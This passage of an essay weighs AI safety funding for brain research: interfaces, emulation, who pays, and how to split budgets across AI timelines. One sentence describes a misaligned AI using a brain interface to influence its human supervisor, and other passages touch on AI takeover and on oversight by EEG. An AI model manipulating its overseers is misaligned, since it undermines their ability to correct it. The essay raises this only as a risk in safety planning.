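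**Enhanced thinking.** The most ambitious hope is that interfaces will make people intelligent enough to keep up with AI. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk thinks Neuralink's first recipient may point to a future in which humans and machines become one. But the current evidence is about reading simple intentions, such as moving a cursor, out of the brain, while improving memory or judgement would probably require putting complex information into it. An interface that could do both might also give a misaligned AI a direct way to influence the person supervising it.

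### Who should pay for interfaces

The earlier objection that anyone who wants interfaces should fund them directly looks strong. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025, far more than emulation research receives in a year, and it has a medical market to aim for. Emulation researchers want to record as many neurons as possible, often in an animal they will later dissect, while an implant has to be safe and last for years. Better electrodes would help both, but that is a reason to fund electrode development rather than emulation research.

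With $10 million, a safety funder could pay for experiments that medical companies have no reason to run, such as testing whether brain signals improve the supervision of AI. The same money would add little to Neuralink's budget.

Implants look unlikely to be ready in time. In the earlier illustration with a 10% yearly chance of transformative AI, if healthy people could get an implant for work in eight years and AI developers took two more years to use it, the chance of being in time would be 35%. Even if implants were ready in time, their safety benefit would be doubtful. Headsets are much closer to ready. A one-year test would again have a 73% chance of being in time, and if headsets improved a model, developers could easily add them to rating sessions.

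To find out whether they do, researchers could record people's EEG while they check AI work that contains planted errors. The researchers would mainly need to measure how many errors the EEG can detect that people don't report, without many false alarms. Developers would have a good reason to try the method on a real model if there were many such errors, but if there were almost none, people could report errors just as well by pressing a button.

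Better oversight of AI would be far more plausible if an implant let someone communicate much faster than speech, or take in complex information faster than by reading. Either result is worth watching for, and would probably come from a company already working on interfaces.

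## How to divide funding between short and long timelines

Other people already pay for interfaces and other products of brain research. Most of the big commitments come from funders who want to cure diseases, build better AI or understand the mind. This matters to AI safety funders because their grants do the most good where nobody else would have paid.

### Who pays now, and why

The Foresight Institute is the clearest example of a funder that supports this work for the sake of AI safety. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* favours practical methods such as low-fidelity emulation over expensive long-term research, but the institute's actual grants are more mixed. Rao names three grantees who presented at the 2024 workshop. Catalin Mitelut is developing a test of whether a model behaves like the animal it copies, which could be useful fairly soon. Logan Collins works on X-ray microscopy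 for mapping brains, and Roman Bauer simulates how a brain develops. Both of these projects would probably take much longer to become useful.

E11 Bio, which developed the barcoding method, has richer backers. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel, and the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation, but gives no amounts. Fickel also founded the Amaranth Foundation, which backed the NeuroAI roadmap. AI safety is one of E11 Bio's aims, alongside treatments for brain disorders and brain-inspired AI. According to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, Convergent Research has put $400 million into about a dozen focused research organisations, an average of roughly $33 million each.

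Governments mostly fund research for its health benefits. For example, NINDS justifies the BRAIN CONNECTS mapping grants by the hope that they will help doctors diagnose and treat brain diseases more precisely. Basic neuroscience gets much less money than medicine. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, or about 1% of the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health.

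The largest recent commitments are private:

| Funder | Commitment | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Astera, neuroscience | More than $600 million over ten years | Explain how brains produce experience, thought and intelligent behaviour |
| Astera, AI | More than $1 billion over ten years | Build brain-inspired AGI that is safe, efficient and aligned |
| Flourish's investors | $500 million | Build AI that uses much less power |
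| Allen Institute, Brain Health | $400 million over 14 years | Treat Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and similar diseases |

SiliconANGLE reports that Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of Flourish's money and that investors including Alphabet's venture fund provided the rest. The Allen Institute figure is from Rice (2026), *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator*.

Astera also hopes its neuroscience will lead to AI that is more naturally aligned with human thinking. It plans to record from many neurons at once, work out the code they use, and then write patterns into the brain to see whether they produce the predicted experience. McCaleb argues that companies have concentrated on transformers and left other designs underexplored. One reason he gives for exploring other designs is that current systems have unsolved safety problems.

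At least one big AI developer is paying for brain recordings too. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) announces money for detailed functional MRI scans, which the researchers will use to improve models of human vision. The announcement doesn't mention safety.

A safety funder can provide only a small share of the money for brain research. Foresight's whole AI safety programme gives out $2–5 million a year across several fields, while Astera's neuroscience commitment alone averages $60 million a year. Much of the money from large private commitments will be spread over 10 to 14 years, so people with no particular interest in short timelines are already paying for a good deal of long-term brain research. But none of these commitments is for a human emulation or a map of the circuits behind compassion.

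### What the 2026 memo estimates

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly calculates how much a grant for emulation research would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It assumes that AGI comes first and that countries then agree to halt AI development. The grant helps if an emulation that would otherwise have come too late is ready before the halt collapses.

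Djbinder starts with how much time a $100 million grant would save after AGI:

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before then | Grant's share of the total | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
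| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The last column is the grant's share multiplied by the time the whole field saves. It hardly changes over the first ten years because two effects roughly cancel. The field gets more done if it has longer, but other people also spend more, so the grant pays for a smaller share of the progress. The three-year figure looks too high, since Djbinder says elsewhere in the memo that even $1 billion would do basically nothing if AGI is less than five years away.

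The next step is to work out what the saved time is worth. In the memo's model of a moratorium, where the build takes *T* months and the halt lasts *L* months on average, the chance that finishing Δ months sooner makes the difference is roughly

(Δ ÷ L) × e^(−T/L)

If the halt is very short, it collapses long before the emulation is ready. If it is very long, the emulation is ready in time anyway. The saved time is worth most when the halt lasts, on average, exactly as long as the build. The chance is then

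Δ ÷ (eT) = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

for a grant that saves 0.3 months of a 12-month build. Djbinder uses 0.3% instead because the halt probably won't be the ideal length. This is fairly cautious, since the formula gives more than 0.3% for any average length between about four months and seven years.

Djbinder then multiplies by the two 10% guesses, for emulations being useful in principle and for countries sustaining a halt. Finally, the memo assumes that having the emulation in time would lower existential risk by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). For the $100 million grant, that gives

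10% × 10% × 0.3% × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. The table also shows what happens if we change one input and give countries a 30% chance of sustaining the halt.

| Grant | Time saved | Basis points per billion dollars, memo | With a 30% chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.05 | 0.15 |

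The model only multiplies its inputs, so tripling any of the probabilities triples the result. Several of the probabilities are little more than guesses, so the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison between grant sizes depends on fewer guesses. The first $10 million achieves half the risk reduction of $100 million, so the next $90 million reduces risk by only about 0.17 basis points per billion dollars. On these numbers, a funder who likes emulation should make a grant of about $10 million rather than $100 million.

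### What the estimate leaves out

The memo's calculation includes only the value of getting an emulation sooner after AGI. A dataset, a wiring map or a better microscope counts only if it brings the emulation closer. So someone can accept every number in the calculation and still think that intermediate outputs are worth a lot.

It also gives no value to an emulation that arrives before AGI. That is reasonable for Djbinder, who expects AGI within 20 years. But on the expert panel's dates, AGI could well take longer, and a human emulation might come first. Someone who takes those dates seriously would have to add the value of an earlier emulation separately.

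It takes very little to change the result. Imagine a $100 million dataset with a 59% chance of being in time, as in the earlier illustration. Suppose it has a 1% chance of working and being adopted, and that it would then lower existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Its expected benefit is

59% × 1% × 10 basis points ≈ 0.06 basis points

which is twice the memo's figure for an emulation grant of the same size. The 1% and the tenth of a point are made up, and nobody has good evidence for either. But they show that a funder can't use the memo to rule out early outputs.

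### An illustrative split between two projects

Suppose a funder has to divide a fixed budget between an early-output project and a long-horizon project. The values below are purely illustrative.

| | Value if timelines are short | Value if timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Early-output project | 3 | 2 |
| Long-horizon project | 0 | 8 |

The early project is useful whether or not transformative AI comes soon. The long-horizon project is useful only if transformative AI comes later, but in that case it is four times as valuable as the early project.

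If *p* is the chance of short timelines, the early project has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The long-horizon project has an expected value of 8(1 − p). Now assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of a project's money adds the same benefit. The value of one more dollar is then the project's expected value divided by the money it already has. The best split makes this equal for both projects, so

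early project's share = (2 + p) ÷ (10 − 7p)

| Chance of short timelines | Early project's share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 30% | 29% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 97% |

With a 60% chance of short timelines, the long-horizon project still gets more than half the money. The split is even at two-thirds. At 90%, the long-horizon project gets more than a fifth, even though it would probably come too late. So believing that short timelines are likely isn't enough to justify funding only early outputs.

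However, this conclusion follows partly from assuming logarithmic returns, which make the first few dollars for any project extremely valuable, so every project with some chance of being useful gets something. If each dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should put everything into the project with the higher expected value. That would be the long-horizon project if the probability of short timelines were below two-thirds, and the early project if it were above.

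Real returns are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a project's benefit is

value × log(1 + money ÷ k)

where a larger *k* means that returns fall more slowly. If *k* is half the funder's whole budget, the long-horizon project gets about 60% of the money when the chance of short timelines is 60%. Once that chance is above 88%, it gets nothing.

This suggests different policies for large and small funders. Someone with $1 million will rarely use up the good opportunities in either project, so they should usually pick one. Someone with $500 million would soon reach diminishing returns in either, so they should split the money between them. A small funder should also look at what everyone else is funding, because what matters is the split across the whole field.

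### Whether money does more good if timelines are short

The values in the example include what AI strategists call leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be right. An unlikely scenario can still deserve a lot of money if the money would be unusually effective there.

Supporters of focusing on short timelines argue that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on AI safety, so each contribution matters more. The risk is probably also higher, so there is more of it to reduce. It is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's, with the same companies and similar AI systems. They also think work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines often doesn't help if AI comes early.

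Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts the points about neglect and risk but argues that they leave out a lot. Longer timelines give funding and the workforce time to grow before the critical period. At the effective altruism community's past growth rate of 10–25% a year, both would be two to six times as large after eight years. People would also understand the problem better, and progress would probably be slower once AI began to automate its own development, giving institutions more time to react.

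The research note also considers how good the future would be if humans avoided an AI takeover, since preventing a takeover is worth more if what follows is better. It gives two people's separate estimates for fully automated AI research arriving by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Both rate the 2035 future highest, at about 1.3 and 1.5 times the value of the 2027 one. They worry more about a few people seizing power if timelines are very short, and about authoritarian governments controlling AI if timelines are very long.

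Someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 scenarios only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in those than in 2035 scenarios. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start today may well meet this test. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend a lot of money well in a short time, so Forethought suggests that they focus on scenarios closer to 2035. It describes its estimates as tentative and says that it could have reached the opposite ranking on another day.

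These adjustments change our example much less than the chance of short timelines and the value of the long-horizon project do. Suppose the original values measured only how much each project reduced risk. With a 90% chance of short timelines, multiplying the long-timeline values by 1.3 to 1.5 lowers the early project's share from 78% to between 71% and 74%. If "long" means 2045 instead of 2035, its share is between 79% and 84% under the same estimates.

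The argument about funders seems strong for brain research, because laboratories grow slowly and a large grant would produce most of its results in the 2030s. The advice for experienced researchers fits tests on existing brain recordings, which a few people could start now.

In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against choosing a single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He recommends hedging towards early arrival, because people will be least prepared then, while keeping some long-term projects going. He suspects that people who work on AI risk have already hedged strongly, and may even have moved from hedging to betting on short timelines.

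Ord gives examples of slow projects that paid off. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also nearly didn't write his book on existential risk because he thought AGI might come too soon. These examples are encouraging, but they are all successes, and we don't hear much about slow projects that failed.

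He also points out that the longer AI takes, the less the world will resemble today's. By 2035 the leading companies and the main AI designs may be different, which is a reason to prefer outputs that don't depend on current AI systems. A wiring map of the hypothalamus would be as accurate in 2035 as it is now, while a method for tuning one kind of language model on brain scans might be obsolete.

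### Whether others will pay later

If timelines are long, other people will probably fund much of the long-term work. Under the assumptions in the memo's table, other spending on emulation is $100 million if AGI is three years away and $3 billion if it is 20 years away. A $100 million grant would therefore be half of total funding in the first case and 3% in the second.

Suppose others would provide half of the long-horizon project's value without the funder's help. The value the funder adds there falls from 8 to 4. The early project's share of the funding then rises from 45% to 62% if short timelines have a 60% chance, and from 78% to 88% if they have a 90% chance.

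This applies to some projects more than others. Companies that want efficient AI will probably pay to study how the cortex learns. Health funders will pay for maps of regions that matter in Alzheimer's disease. Both have much less reason to fund research on why animals help each other, so a safety funder can't count on anyone else to fund it later.

### Keeping the option open

A funder doesn't have to choose now between paying for a whole long-term project and giving it nothing. Imagine a $100 million project that could start with a $10 million pilot. Suppose there is a 60% chance of short timelines, and that it will be clear within five years whether they were right. Starting with the pilot and paying the rest only if timelines turn out to be long would cost, on average,

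$10 million + 40% × $90 million = $46 million

That leaves an expected $54 million for other things but delays the project. If transformative AI then has a 3% chance of arriving each year, a five-year delay reduces the project's chance of finishing before it arrives by about a seventh. That looks like a good trade unless the delay would do other damage, such as losing a trained team.

In practice the evidence will be less clear, because AI progress might slow down for a year and then speed up again. But funders will learn something by 2030, and the pilot might reveal problems with the project itself.

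Carboncopies makes a similar argument for starting emulation research now. If using AI systems to do AI research turns out not to be cost-effective, AGI may require new insights, some of which may have to come from the human brain. Carboncopies expects people to know within a few years whether this is happening. In this scenario, however, emulation research helps people build AGI. That might be a good hedge for someone who wants AGI, but it is what critics of emulation research fear. A safety funder would want to put the option money into something less likely to speed up AI.

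Some parts of a project take years, such as training specialists, growing neurons and breeding animals, so a funder who waits until 2030 to start can't make up all the lost time by spending more.

### Handing unfinished work to AI

The example gives the long-horizon project no value if timelines are short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people could give even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda to a capable AI system and ask it to continue the work. Without an agenda, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

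If that raises the unfinished project's value under short timelines from 0 to 1, and short timelines have a 90% chance, the early project's share of funding falls from 78% to 63%. So a small change in an unfinished project's value matters a good deal when short timelines are likely.

The argument is more convincing for ideas than for laboratories. A careful account of which experiments would reveal the update rules, and how to check the answer, might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. It could help people direct an AI system better at neuroscience than they are, and would give them a way to check its work. Half a wiring map could also help if it included the right circuit. A half-built microscope factory would be worth much less, because an economy with very capable AI could build its own.

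### Projects that help either way

Some projects would be useful whether timelines are short or long. Suppose one is worth 2.5 if timelines are short and 5 if they are long. It has a higher expected value than either of the other projects when the chance of short timelines is between about 55% and 86%, even though it isn't the best choice in either scenario. A funder who is unsure about timelines should look especially hard for projects like this.

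A validated emulation of a fly or larval fish brain is one candidate for funding. It could plausibly exist in three to eight years, and Schons's estimates for larger brains are conditional on it. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a project on a small brain could show how much data a model needs, how good the data must be, and which structures the model can leave out. If every neuron turned out to need hundreds of molecular measurements, funders could avoid wasting billions of dollars on trying to emulate mouse and human brains. The direct benefit to AI safety looks small, though, so the main reason to fund the project would be to learn whether to continue to larger brains.

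Test maps of small pieces of the mouse hypothalamus could be useful on both short and long timelines. They might reveal part of a circuit for social behaviour, and they would help guide a larger map. The same microscopes could later map other regions. A funder might instead start by testing brain data on existing AI models, which would be quicker but would do less for long-term research.

### Health benefits

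Brain research might also lead to treatments. Funders who want to do as much good as possible overall should count these health benefits, but those spending a budget reserved for AI safety shouldn't. Counting them could lead a safety funder to choose a project that is excellent for treating Alzheimer's disease and nearly useless for safety.

A safety funder can still benefit from health funding by paying only for the extra work that safety requires. Suppose a medical project is already going to map part of the hypothalamus for $30 million, and adding the regions and labels needed to study social drives would cost $6 million. The safety funder then gets a $36 million map for $6 million. This works only if the medical team can meet the safety funder's deadline. The Allen Institute's new programme runs until about 2040, which may suit patients but is too slow for a funder worried about the next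 ten years.

If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s, it might find treatments without most of today's research. This possibility also weakens the case for funding slow projects for their health benefits, although getting a treatment a few years earlier would still help patients.

### Comparison with other AI safety spending

The split between early and long-term brain research doesn't determine how much to spend on brain research in the first place. Add a third option to the example, ordinary AI safety research, worth 5 if timelines are short and 4 if they are long. These numbers are illustrative too. With logarithmic returns, the shares become:

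| Chance of short timelines | Early brain outputs | Long-horizon brain research | Ordinary AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| 90% | 34% | 9% | 57% |

Ordinary safety research gets the largest share of funding in both cases because it is useful whether timelines are short or long. Someone who thought it was ten times as valuable as brain research would give it nearly all the funding, whatever they believed about timelines.

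In the memo, Djbinder thinks a $10 million emulation grant might be worth making, at 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, but that a $100 million one probably isn't, at 0.3. That implies a rough funding threshold between 0.3 and 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, which we can assume is 1.

A project to map the mouse hypothalamus, test its circuits and try the results in AI systems might cost $60 million, so it would have to reduce existential risk by 0.06 basis points on average. The earlier estimate gave such a project about a 14% chance of being both relevant and in time. If it then had a 5% chance of finding something that developers used, the required benefit in that case would be

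0.06 ÷ (14% × 5%) ≈ 9 basis points

or about 0.09 percentage points. That doesn't seem absurd for a discovery about how to make AI care about people, though the 5% is a guess, and a critic who put it at 0.1% would require a benefit of more than 4 percentage points.

Cheap tests are easier to justify. Suppose a test of brain data on existing models costs $1 million and has a 73% chance of being in time, as before. If it has even a 1% chance of leading to something developers use, that use would need to reduce risk by only about 0.0014 percentage points to justify the test's cost. This ignores the cost of collecting more data if the test succeeds, but the funder could decide whether to pay for that after seeing the result.
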